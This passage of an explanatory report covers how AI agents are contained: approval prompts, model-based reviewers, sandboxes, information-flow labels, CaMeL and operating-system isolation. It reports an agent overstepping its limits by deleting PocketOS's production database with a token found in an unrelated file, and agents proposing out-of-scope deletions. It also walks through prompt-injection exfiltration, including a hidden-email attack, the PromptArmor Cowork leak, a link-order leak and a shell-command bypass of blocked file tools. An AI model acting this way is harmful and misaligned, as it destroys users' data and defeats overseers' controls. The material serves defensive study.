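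| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in one place | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more facts. Stating the combined effect may have helped further, but with 20 people per group, the difference between the last two prompts could be chance. The better prompts also took at least twice as long to answer as the short description. If an agent asks 720 times, a person can't be expected to spend 33 seconds on each prompt, so informative prompts are practical only if there are few of them.

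Another option is to run the command in a sandbox first and show the approver what changed. In one case from *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a user asked Claude Code to run a deployment tool that also overwrote part of the project's source code. Claude Code's reviewing model allowed the command because the user had requested exactly that. A report of the tool's effects showed the overwritten file, which gave an approver enough information to block the command. This works for changes to files, but a trial run can't safely include sending an email or paying a bill.

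### Asking only about serious actions

Agents could ask for approval only before actions that are hard to undo. Microsoft engineers argue in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026) that if every meaningful action needs approval, the person is still running the system "one click at a time". They would reserve human review for irreversible actions with serious consequences. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) suggests that logs and later checks may be enough for low-risk steps, and recommends that agents choose reversible actions where they can, such as saving a draft or moving a file to the recycle bin.

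Software then has to identify which actions are serious, which is often hard to tell from a command's text. An agent in a sandbox can ask only when an action would reach outside it, but then it could delete every page of the website without asking and still have to ask before downloading a harmless package.

The timing of prompts also matters. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that places checks where they should save the most time, by weighing the time each interruption takes against the time needed to redo work after a mistake. In a test with 48 people, tasks took 13.5% less time than when people checked only at the end, and 81% preferred the intermediate checks. The study covered ordinary errors, not attacks, but it suggests that people don't object to prompts as such.

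### Approving a whole plan

A plan explains the purpose of several steps, which most people can judge more easily than a shell command. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so they are clearly reading the plans. But people also reject plans because they want a different design or have changed their minds, so the higher rate doesn't mean they catch 13 times as many dangers.

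The agent also writes the plan before it does the work. A developer might approve "redesign the home page and run the tests", and the agent might then find a bug report containing hidden instructions. Unless software checks each action against the plan, the developer's approval won't stop the agent from following those instructions. Even without an attack, the agent will need steps that nobody foresaw. Plan approval works best for agreeing on the goal and its limits, which a policy can then enforce.

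### Remembering earlier answers

"Always allow" removes repeated questions, but people often apply it too broadly. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43% had allowed programs such as Python, which can run almost anything. Trębacz and colleagues found similar rules inside OpenAI, including one that always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with the safety checks off.

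Repeated approval isn't a reliable sign of what someone wants, either. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) studied how people decide on requests so that software could make those decisions for them. Salerno and colleagues caution that a long record of approvals may reflect fatigue. If it does, software that learned from those approvals would keep repeating them.

People could instead set rules before they start. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who had no software background. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. One group reviewed every action. A second group reviewed only the actions that a model didn't approve for them. The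 third chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, similar to the choices Windows offers for an agent's access to folders.

People who set rules blocked about 40% of the excessive actions, compared with 60% for those who reviewed every action and 54% for those who had a model's help. The rule-setters had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, postponing most decisions, and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Setting rules may have made them feel protected, but Yan didn't test that explanation, and all three groups reported similar levels of control.

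Yan's results also suggest that showing people fewer prompts may not make them careful. People saw only ten prompts, which included all seven excessive actions the model had passed to them, and they still approved 46% of the excessive actions. Some of these actions were fairly harmless, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, and no real money was at stake. But fatigue can't explain much of the result after so few prompts. People sometimes approve an action because it seems helpful, even though they never asked for it.

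### Letting a second model answer

Anthropic introduced its automatic reviewer, auto mode, in March 2026. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), new interactive sessions start in auto mode on every plan from version 2.1.283 onward. Anthropic describes how it handles a proposed action:

1. Claude Code allows file reads, edits inside the project and anything covered by a narrow "allow" rule.
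2. For other actions, a model makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking.
3. If it would block the action, it considers the same action again with step-by-step reasoning.
4. If it still objects, Claude gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue.
5. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user.

The second check reduced the share of ordinary actions blocked needlessly from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it also blocked fewer dangerous ones. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex's reviewer handles only requests to leave the sandbox.

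Both companies published error rates. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the products independently. The test tasks included cancelling jobs and deleting old files, and many requests left out a limit the user had in mind.

| Reviewer | Test | Share wrongly approved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 52 real actions that exceeded the user's request (Anthropic) | 17% |
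| Claude Code | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data (Anthropic) | 5.7% |
| Claude Code | 1,053 dangerous commands (Anthropic) | 11% |
| Codex | Artificial cases of overreach (Trębacz and colleagues) | 9.7% |
| Codex | Artificial prompt injections (Trębacz and colleagues) | 0.7% |
| Claude Code | 24 out-of-scope actions on ambiguous tasks (Yang and colleagues) | 54% |
| Codex | 84 out-of-scope actions on ambiguous tasks (Yang and colleagues) | 93% |

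The independent results look much worse mainly because the reviewers didn't know the rules the agents were breaking. In one task, a user asked an agent to delete old experiment files but meant only their own. The agent proposed deleting someone else's, and the reviewer approved. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions across the three products tested, 132 broke a rule that wasn't in the request or anything else the agent had read.

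When Yang and colleagues added the missing limits to the requests, the reviewers wrongly approved 8% of the same actions in Claude Code and 20 to 26% in Codex. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. Using a stronger reviewing model didn't help Codex. A developer may therefore gain more from adding "only change files in the website's repository" to a request than from using a stronger reviewing model.

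#### A fallible model guarding another

The reviewer is also a language model, so it can make the same kinds of mistakes as the agent. In Yang and colleagues' test, Qwen Code, a third coding agent, used the same model as both agent and reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled OpenAI's reviewer into approving commands, and they don't expect such systems to offer firm guarantees. They also warn that a model hiding its intentions could make a request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer doesn't monitor.

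Anthropic tries to make its reviewer harder to fool by showing it only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. The reviewer doesn't see the agent's arguments for an action, and hidden instructions in a web page don't reach it directly. But it also misses useful facts. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks a job number from a list, the reviewer can't see whose job it is. Yang and colleagues found that once the limits were clear, showing reviewers what the agent's tools had returned cut wrong approvals from 9% to 2%. But they didn't test attacks on the reviewer, so their result doesn't show whether the extra information is worth the risk.

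Comparing the reviewer with a perfect guard is too strict, because the usual alternative is a tired person. Anthropic sensibly describes auto mode as a big improvement for someone who would otherwise turn prompts off, but arguably a step back for someone who does check every action. The company still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that it also argues for fixed limits on files, networks and where code runs, so that safety doesn't depend on prompts or models alone.

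### Microsoft's principle that users approve everything

Microsoft's security goals for agents on Windows include the rule that "Users approve all queries for user data as well as actions taken." Taken literally, this rule would be unworkable, because approving the 10,000 Codex actions at 16 seconds each would take roughly 45 hours, and hardly anyone would still be reading the prompts by the end.

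Microsoft applies the rule less literally. The same page says that users should be able to review an agent's steps, approve the plan and monitor its execution, and Windows lets them give an agent lasting access to their folders. If one click on "Allow always" counts as approving every later use of those folders, the principle is achievable but requires much less than it seems to. Apple's option to make a Mac app ask each time is closer to the literal rule, and would be just as tiring with a busy agent.

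### The case for keeping prompts

Approval prompts stop some harm. In Yan's study, people who were asked to approve every action blocked 60% of the excessive ones, and one of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees described an agent that asked to delete the C: drive. The user is also often the only one who knows an unstated limit. A developer who meant only their own files can reject an action on someone else's if the prompt shows whose files they are, but a reviewing model has no information about that limit.

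Watching an agent can also help people. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) had people use manipulative websites, doing some tasks alone and supervising an agent on others. According to Hossain and colleagues, supervising helped people avoid the manipulation, but it also narrowed their attention and took mental effort. Salerno and colleagues found that developers learn what agents do mainly from what they can observe and review. A new user who sees a few dozen requests will probably learn which commands are normal for a project, and may then write better rules. This is a good reason to start with more prompts and reduce them later.

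Prompts can also make responsibility clearer. Even where the system's logs don't distinguish the agent's actions from the developer's, a record of approvals shows what the developer agreed to. However, that record is only as informative as the prompt. A developer who approved "python3 setup.py" agreed to run a script, and it would be unfair to treat that approval as consent to everything the script deleted.

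## Harm done with access that was granted

A permission check covers one access at a time, but harm may come from a sequence of accesses. An agent that is allowed to open a mailbox and connect to a website can read private mail and then send it to a stranger, without exceeding any limit its user has set.

### A leak made of permitted steps

Suppose Alice's assistant is allowed to read her mail and contact one outside site, files.example, where she keeps documents she shares with other people. A proxy blocks every other site. A stranger sends her an email with hidden instructions, and Alice asks the assistant to summarise her unread mail.

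1. The assistant opens the stranger's email. Alice has let it read her mail, so the system allows this.
2. The hidden text tells the model to find letters from Alice's bank and upload them to files.example, using an access key included in the email. No permission check applies here, because the model is only processing text it already has.
3. The assistant opens the bank's letters, under the same permission as before.
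4. It connects to files.example and uploads them. The site is on the proxy's list, so the proxy lets the connection through.

The key belongs to the stranger's account on files.example, so the stranger can now download the letters. Both permissions Alice granted were reasonable, and the assistant needed both for its ordinary work.

In January 2026, the security company PromptArmor got files out of Claude Cowork in a very similar way, according to Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, a running collection of such cases. Cowork could connect only to listed domains, but one of them was Anthropic's own service for developers. PromptArmor's hidden instructions included its own Anthropic key and had the agent upload the user's files to PromptArmor's account.

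Other ways for data to leak have been just as easy to overlook. The default list of allowed sites in Antigravity, Google's coding tool, included a service where anyone can set up an address and see what is sent to it. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without approval, and opening such an email could load an image from an attacker's server and send data in the request.

### The combination rule

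The "lethal trifecta" that Apple cites comes from Willison's June 2025 post *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. The post implies that a single agent shouldn't combine private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three prevents the attack, whatever the model does.

An alternative is to detect the hostile text, but Willison distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, since an attacker can keep trying until one gets through. A study from October 2025, which he describes in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), is good evidence for this view. In it, 14 researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. The original papers reported almost no successful attacks on most of these defences. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they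 got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time, and people in a prize competition beat all of them.

Models have become harder to fool since then. In August 2026, Anthropic published a test it had commissioned from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 attempted injections worked against its newest models in Claude Code's auto mode. Willison wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem, but he wanted more independent confirmation. He gave the example of a malicious software package whose instructions tell the agent to download "model files" before running the tests. The download command is itself the attack, but it looks like ordinary setup to a reviewing model. The test result is encouraging, but it covered 72 scenarios and doesn't settle how the product would fare against someone who keeps revising the attack.

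Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have at most two of these three properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three properties shouldn't run unless a person or another reliable check approves its actions. The main difference from Willison's version is the phrase about changing things, which covers attacks that delete data or spend money as well as those that steal information. Willison welcomed this change but later objected that Meta's diagram marked an agent with the first and third properties as "safe" (simonw, 2025, *New prompt injection papers*, Hacker News). A hijacked agent without private data can still do damage, for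 instance by filling in web forms with abuse.

Meta works through an email assistant much like Alice's:

| Property removed | Meta's restriction | What Alice loses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | The assistant reads mail only from trusted senders | Help with mail from anyone new |
| Private data | It has no access to real sensitive data, as in a test environment | Almost everything she wanted it for |
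| Acting or communicating | It writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft | Automatic replies to strangers |

So the rule forbids the assistant many people want most, one that knows the whole inbox and answers incoming mail while its owner is asleep. It also forbids a coding agent that reads public bug reports, works on private code and publishes the result unattended. Meta concedes that the rule fits some popular uses badly, such as background jobs where stopping to consult a person is disruptive or ineffective. It also notes that some users confirm warnings blindly.

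Some of the loss is avoidable because the limit covers only what an agent can do at any one time. Meta's example is an agent that starts with web access and no private data, then permanently gives up outside communication before it opens internal systems. The agent may still carry a hostile instruction from the web into those systems, but it can no longer send anything out.

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, addresses the last of Willison's three conditions by limiting the network requests that could carry data to an attacker. It doesn't stop injections from affecting ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's security chief described it as a tool for people at elevated risk, because it makes ChatGPT less useful.

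Other safe designs have a similar drawback. In June 2025, Luca Beurer-Kellner, who had helped demonstrate the GitHub attack a month earlier, published *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* with ten colleagues. They write that the patterns deliberately prevent agents from "solving arbitrary tasks" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The maker of a general-purpose agent therefore can't simply adopt them.

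### PocketOS

The combination rule is aimed at attackers, but an agent can misuse legitimate access even when no attacker is involved. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. The fullest first-hand account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane.

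1. The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found that some credentials didn't match.
2. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database.
3. It looked for a token that would let it do so and found one in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created this token to add and remove domain names.
4. It sent one request to Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. The token was valid, so Railway deleted the volume.

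The deleted volume held production data, and the backups attached to it seemed to be gone too. The deletion took nine seconds. On Saturday morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy and began rebuilding the rest from payment records, calendars and emails. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Railway recovered the data on Sunday from backups it keeps elsewhere.

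When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of what caused the action, although the press gave this "confession" a lot of attention. There is stronger evidence that the written rules failed. The agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them, but nothing outside the model enforced those instructions.

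Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token could have been narrower. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens couldn't be restricted by operation, environment or resource, so every one was "effectively root". Railway's reply, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, lists narrower kinds, including tokens for a single project or environment. PocketOS's token covered the entire account, and Abdelwahab admits that the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. Both can be partly right. A token for staging alone would have protected the production database. But apart from a sign-in system meant for third-party apps, none of the kinds Abdelwahab lists is limited to an operation such as changing domain names, so a production token could probably still have deleted the volume.

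A sandbox that let the agent read only the staging project would have prevented this deletion, because the agent would never have found the token. The default sandboxes of Codex and Claude Code would not have hidden the file, since they let commands read nearly the whole disk. A list of approved sites would have helped only if the staging job didn't need Railway's interface, which presumably serves both staging and production. For people who can't hide every credential from a coding agent, Willison recommends that any it can see belong to non-production accounts with strict spending limits.

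Railway used to delay only the deletions made in its dashboard, by 48 hours, while deletions sent by programs took effect immediately. Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that it had extended the delay to both, citing the PocketOS incident. The delay would have made the mistake easy to undo, though it wouldn't have prevented it. Crane also wanted a confirmation step that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner.

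The Rule of Two would have allowed all of this. The agent had access to sensitive systems and could change them, but as far as anyone has reported, it wasn't processing hostile input, so it had only two of the three properties. Meta states that the rule doesn't protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges. The underlying problem, as OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) explains, is that a valid credential may let an agent into a system but doesn't establish which actions anyone has authorised.

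### Labels that travel with the data

Alice wants her assistant to read her bank's letters and to use files.example, but not to send the letters there. Information-flow control, which computer scientists developed in the 1970s, can express this restriction. It attaches labels to data, and the labels restrict where the data, or anything derived from it, may go.

Under one such rule, the web-fetching tool in Claude's chat product would open an address only if the user had typed it or a search had returned it. If the model followed a hidden instruction to add Alice's recent answers to an address and fetch it, the tool would not open it, because the model had composed the address.

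Ayush Paul found that the tool also opened links on pages it had already fetched, a gap Willison described in July 2026. Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and a message telling the model to find its user's profile by following the links. The tool permitted every address, but the order in which the model opened them spelled out the user's name, home city and employer to Paul. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links.

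A full system carries labels through every calculation. Suppose each label lists the people who may read a piece of data. An email from Bob has the readers {Alice, Bob}, and a salary file has {Alice, Carol}. A summary that draws on both may go only to people who could read both:

readers(summary) = readers(email) ∩ readers(file) = {Alice}

The system refuses to send the summary to Bob, although Bob wrote half of the material. A second label records sources and, unlike the first, grows when material is combined, so the summary counts as coming from both the email and the file. The system treats the summary as untrusted if either source is untrusted.

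Language models fit badly into this scheme because any part of a model's input can influence any part of its output, so the output has to inherit the labels of everything the model has read. Pirch and colleagues found that all four agents they studied put trusted and untrusted material into a shared context. If the labels were strictly enforced, such an agent would soon be unable to send anything.

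### CaMeL

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) avoids this by dividing the work between two models. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, called it a break from two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress". CaMeL builds on his 2023 proposal to separate the model that plans from the model that reads untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL adds labels for each value's sources and readers.

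Suppose Alice asks for the restaurant's address in Lisa's latest email to be sent to Bob. The first model, the planner, sees only this request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, roughly like this:

```python
email = get_latest_email(sender="Lisa")
address = ask_reader("Find the restaurant's address", email)
send_message(recipient="Bob", text=address)
```

1. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the first line and fetches the email. It labels the email as coming from Lisa, with Lisa and Alice as its readers.
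2. On the second line, the interpreter passes the email to the second model, the reader. This model has no tools. It returns a piece of text, and the planner never sees the email.
3. The interpreter stores the text as the address and gives it the email's labels.
4. Before the third line runs, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. Bob isn't among the readers, so it either blocks the message or asks Alice to confirm.

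If Lisa's email contains an instruction to forward Alice's bank letters, the instruction may well fool the reader, but the reader cannot open or send anything. The program already contains every action the agent will take, so the worst the reader can do here is return a false address, which would send Bob to the wrong restaurant.

Splitting the models doesn't protect every task. Suppose Alice wants a bank statement sent to "the accountant's address in the last email". The planner's program is correct, but an attacker who controls the email can supply a different address. The system detects this from the labels, which show that the address came from an untrusted source and that the recipient isn't among the statement's permitted readers.

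Experiments on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks under attack, confirm that security depends heavily on the labels. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with its policy checks turned off, and 138 of 141 attacks succeeded in one category with the model MiMo-v2.5. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack.

Two injections succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation. In one, the user had asked the agent to make a payment according to a document, a case CaMeL's designers regard as outside what it can protect against. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark counted this as a successful attack because the quotation contained the attacker's text.

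Papers differ on how much CaMeL reduces an agent's usefulness. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the loss in completed tasks as comparatively modest, given how much more secure CaMeL was than simpler defences. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that the agent's usefulness collapsed in its reruns once the policy checks were on. Different models and policies may explain some of the gap, and the second paper also promotes a rival system.

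*Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that fewer tasks will fail as models become better at planning and writing code. That is plausible for tasks that fail because the planner writes a faulty program. Better models won't help when the program is right but the policy blocks a message Alice wanted to send, as with Bob and the restaurant. Asking her each time would let the task finish but bring back approval prompts.

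The hardest tasks are those in which untrusted text is supposed to determine what the agent does. One AgentDojo task tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In two of the reruns without policy checks, the planner, which couldn't see the file, wrote a program that could call any of the tools depending on what the file said. This gave control back to whoever wrote the file. Coding agents constantly face a milder form of the problem, because each test result affects what they do next. It is hard to see how a plan written in advance could cover that.

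### What later work has added

*The LLMbda Calculus* presents an information-flow system called RANDORI and reports that it achieved near-perfect security on AgentDojo while completing at least as many tasks as an unprotected agent. If others can reproduce this, much of CaMeL's loss in completed tasks comes from its particular design rather than from the use of labels. The paper also finds that four systems of this kind fail on much the same few cases, such as the payment dictated by a document, and takes these to be the limit of the method. When the user has told the agent to obey a document, labels cannot separate the document's legitimate instructions from an attacker's.

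*CaMeLoT* adds rules about the order of events, written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. A rule could require, for example, that an agent never contact an outside site after opening a medical record, or that it always eventually delete a temporary copy. Because CaMeL's plan is a program, software can check it against some rules before it runs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* extends CaMeL to groups of agents, where an instruction hidden in a database may pass from the agent that reads it to another with more access.

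### AgenticOS

In June 2026, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, mostly at the Chinese technology company Tencent, proposed moving such checks into a new kind of operating system, *AgenticOS*. They argue that users authorise a task, but today's systems let agents perform general actions, such as opening files and starting programs, which an attacker can combine to do something the user didn't authorise. AgenticOS would offer agents only specific operations.

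1. Before an agent starts, it needs a manifest, a declaration of the documents, sites, tools and outputs its task involves, and of the points where a person must confirm.
2. The system builds an environment containing only the operations in the manifest, such as "run unit test" or "send message". If the manifest doesn't mention the network, the environment has no network functions at all.
3. When the agent requests an operation, a layer called the Logic Shutter compares it with the manifest and with the labels on the data.
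4. A separate gateway carries out the approved operation. It holds the passwords and tokens, and the agent never receives a copy.

An agent might fetch some data, summarise it, write a document and upload it, and each operation could pass its own check even if the sequence leaks sensitive data. Zhao and colleagues' AgenticOS would look for paths from sensitive inputs to outside destinations before the agent runs, and require a person to approve the risky ones.

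In theory, this would have saved PocketOS's database. There would have been no reason to include the file with the token in the manifest for a staging job, and no operation for deleting a production volume.

But Zhao and colleagues call AgenticOS a "conceptual architecture". They report no working system or tests, so nobody knows how many attacks it would stop or how many tasks it would break. They expect it to be slower than ordinary system calls, and existing software wouldn't run in it unmodified. They acknowledge that some leaks would remain, since an agent can encode information in the timing of its requests or in its choice between two harmless wordings.

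Authorising purposes also has limits. No software can work out the true purpose of arbitrary code, as the paper acknowledges, so the system checks what an agent has declared. Someone trustworthy has to write or approve the manifest, and sandbox policies present the same difficulty. Some of the permitted operations are also very broad. "Run unit test", for example, runs a program that a coding agent may have written a minute earlier. Unless the system confines the test as well, the agent can regain much of the general computing power that AgenticOS is supposed to take away.

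### Operating system or agent software?

An operating system is well placed to enforce limits because it handles every file and connection, and a model's arguments have no effect on it. Checks inside an agent's own software are easier to get around. By default, Antigravity's file tools wouldn't open files that a project had told Git to ignore, which often contain passwords. In one attack, these tools blocked the model, so it read the file with a shell command instead. A kernel check on that file would have applied to both the tools and the shell command.

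The operating system has very little information about the content an agent handles. If Alice's assistant reads forty emails and then sends a paragraph to files.example, the kernel can record that one process opened some files and later made a connection, but it can't determine which emails the paragraph draws on or whether Alice asked for it. It could cut off the network for any process that has opened her mail, which is safe but also stops the assistant from sending the reply she wanted.

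The agent's software has the missing information. It receives Alice's request and, if it is built like CaMeL, can follow each value from the email to the message. Pirch and colleagues suggest treating this software as a kernel, with the model as an untrusted user and the tools as system calls. The comparison is useful mostly because it shows what protection the agent's software lacks. A real kernel is protected from the programs it controls, but a hostile command may be able to alter the agent's software.

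It makes sense for the agent's software to track the labels and for the operating system to make sure nothing can bypass it. The model's commands would run in a sandbox without a network connection or any saved keys. A separate program outside the sandbox would hold the keys, check the labels and make the connections. AgenticOS is built this way, and a coding agent on an existing system could be too, because the sandboxes and proxies already exist. Labelling is the hard part, because a build tool reads thousands of files and writes one result, and the safe label for that result may be so strict that the developer can't publish the website.

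Even with this arrangement, the service receiving the request still has to make some checks. Crane's computer and Cursor may not have had a record that the volume in the request held production data, but Railway did, so it was the right place to delay the deletion.

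## Why there is no agreed way to isolate agents

By December 2026, someone who wanted to contain an agent could give it an account, restrict the app it runs in, offer it a list of actions, put it in a sandbox or write it a policy. The people who build these controls agree on much, above all that a model shouldn't police itself. But they disagree about which layer should enforce the limits, whether an agent needs its own identity, what a permission should cover, who sets the defaults, and how to tell whether a boundary holds. Practice has nearly converged for confining a coding agent's commands, but not for most other jobs.

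### Which layer enforces the limits

Microsoft wants the operating system to isolate agents. Its best argument is that the kernel handles every file request and connection, including those from programs the agent starts. In June 2026, Microsoft described containment and identity as basic parts of Windows that extend security "beyond the app and model into the OS".

Silverlock, writing for Cloudflare, would enforce limits in the network and in the agent's harness. The harness receives the full details of a request such as "update this customer's record", so it can allow reads and refuse updates. Whether the agent is reading or updating, the kernel may receive only an encrypted connection to a database.

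But the harness itself needs protection. The four agents that Pirch and colleagues studied didn't separate file access control from the handling of incoming text, so an attacker who takes over one part of such a harness can probably take over the rest. Silverlock partly addresses this with two boundaries that fail independently, so a request that exploits a bug in the harness still has to get past the network's rules.

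Aravind also argues for a check above the kernel, because a shell inside a container can still run the wrong command. Aravind's AgentWall took an average of 0.2 milliseconds to reach a decision, so speed is not an obstacle. However, it covers only the actions that agents send through it, and Aravind doesn't claim it could stop someone who already controls the computer.

A system can require an action to pass all of these layers, so nobody has to choose just one, but the layers then have to be coordinated. Silverlock's harness and network controls, for example, share a record of the task and its current limits, and if that record fails, both have to refuse requests. Zhao and colleagues' proposal differs more from the others because AgenticOS would replace the system calls that existing sandboxes filter.

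### Whether the agent is its own principal

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wants agents to have their own credentials, tied to whoever operates them. NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* criticises the common habit of giving an agent a person's password or account, because nobody can then tell the agent's actions from the person's. Microsoft follows the same reasoning with its agent accounts and Entra identities.

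Mitch Ashley, an analyst quoted in Cloud Native Now's *Microsoft Introduces Execution Containers to Keep AI Agents in Check*, thought that as long as MXC wasn't yet a security boundary, the main question was which identity an agent acts under and what that identity can reach.

Under the Mac's design, the agent instead stays in its user's account, and macOS checks which app is requesting access. Nobody has to create a separate account, share folders with it or reinstall the build tools. Claude Code and Codex normally run in the developer's session for much the same reason, and NIST concedes that many developers prefer to work locally.

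Readers commenting on NIST's post raised a better objection to separate identities. One wrote that every identity can be known and every authorisation valid while it is still unclear whether the agent is acting within the authority it originally received. In the PocketOS deletion, for example, Railway would still have deleted the volume if the agent had used its own name but held the same token. A separate identity makes logs clearer and lets an organisation shut off one agent, but somebody still has to limit what that identity can do.

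### What a permission covers

Linux mostly attaches permissions to resources, such as files and connections, because the kernel can check those without information about their purpose. macOS attaches them to apps, which people recognise. App Intents, AppFunctions and connectors attach them to actions, so the system can show Alice that an agent is trying to message Bob. Silverlock and Zhao and colleagues would attach them to the task, because that is what the user asked for.

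Silverlock gives the example of a finance team's nightly job, in which an agent fetches a settlement report from a payment processor, compares it with two ledgers and posts a summary to a chat channel.

1. The team writes a template for the task once, listing what the agent may read and where it may post.
2. Each night, the system grants only what the template, the team's own authority and the rules of the data's owners all allow.
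3. The agent requests the ledgers. Before releasing them, the system removes the agent's access to the processor and to an outside support service.
4. Every control has to confirm that it has adopted the tighter limits. If one doesn't, the agent never gets the data.
5. The agent posts its summary, because the finance channel is still open.

Silverlock calls this a "Trust Ratchet", because access can only shrink until someone authorises a new task. The ratchet would have prevented the leak of Alice's bank letters if someone had marked her mail as sensitive and the policy had then cut off files.example.

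That proviso is the weak point, because someone has to classify the data, and Silverlock admits that coarse classifications will block harmless work. Templates also suit a nightly job much better than a request to fix a bug, which may involve anything in the project. According to Silverlock, Google's Beyond Zero design instead uses a reasoning engine for each decision. This is more flexible, but the engine has to infer what an action is for, and an attacker's text can influence that inference.

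### Who sets the defaults

Petri reports that Microsoft's MXC lets developers choose the level of isolation, administrators manage permissions centrally, and users mark files as read-only for agents or block access to the browser, screen capture and location. Apple gives users more of the final say, even over an employer's security software. This protects employees' private messages, but employers can reasonably object that security software doesn't protect the company if any employee can switch it off.

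Most developers get whatever defaults the makers of their agent chose, and those makers disagree. Codex starts with its sandbox on and Claude Code with its sandbox off. The best argument for leaving it off is that developers may abandon an agent if its sandbox breaks their build tools on the first day. But if the sandbox is off by default, few people will later look for the setting to turn it on.

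Silverlock would adjust the default permissions using evidence from earlier runs. If many successful runs never use a permission, the system proposes removing it. If tasks keep failing when a request is refused, it proposes broader access. A person has to approve either change, because an attacker could repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine, and an unused permission may be needed in a rare emergency. Approved changes apply only to later tasks. This is sensible for a company with staff to review the proposals, but a family PC has nobody to do this.

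### How to test a boundary

Aravind tested AgentWall, and Wang and Zheng tested Sandlock, by running short lists of sample actions. Such tests take little effort, and a developer can repeat them after every update, but they don't include attempts to get around the rules.

Pirch and colleagues therefore attacked working agents, leaving out coding agents because those usually have tighter controls. This is more informative, but the results depend on the attackers' skill and persistence, and they are hard to apply to other products. Counting known vulnerabilities is no substitute, because more people look for flaws in popular software. OpenClaw had more than 100 published vulnerabilities by spring 2026, 46 of them of high or critical severity, but it was also one of the most popular projects on GitHub.

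Zhao and colleagues want mathematical proof that agents are isolated, and they cite seL4, a small kernel whose isolation researchers have proved, as evidence that this is possible. Their own guarantees would still depend on sound hardware and a trustworthy manifest. If someone gave an agent access to two folders, a proof that it can't leave them also wouldn't stop it from deleting files in the wrong one.

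These tests measure different things, so nobody can compare their results directly. A sandbox may block every forbidden read but break half of a developer's tasks, while a model that reviews the agent's actions may let the tasks finish but miss one attack in ten.

### The four systems side by side

| Question | Windows | macOS | Android | Linux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which layer enforces limits? | Kernel, through accounts and containers | Privacy checks on apps, and Seatbelt | App sandbox and permission system | Kernel, through tools someone sets up |
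| Is the agent a principal? | In a workspace or session container | No, the app is | Only as an app | Only if the owner creates a user |
| What does a permission cover? | Folders, connectors or a policy's resources | An app's access to folders and other apps | Declared functions, or up to six apps | Files, system calls and connections |
| Who sets the defaults? | Microsoft, administrators, agent makers | Apple, then the user | Google, phone makers, administrators | Agent makers or the computer's owner |
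| How can outsiders test it? | Read MXC's code, probe the rest | Probe a largely closed system | Read and attack mostly public code | Read and attack public code |

### Where the disagreement comes from

Operating systems isolate agents differently because each extends the controls it already had. Windows developed around office use, with accounts and administrators, so Microsoft gave agents accounts and gave administrators policies. Apple had spent years requiring Mac apps to get the user's consent, so it split those permissions more finely. Android already isolated every app. Linux has excellent tools for confining processes, but no single company decides how a desktop should use them.

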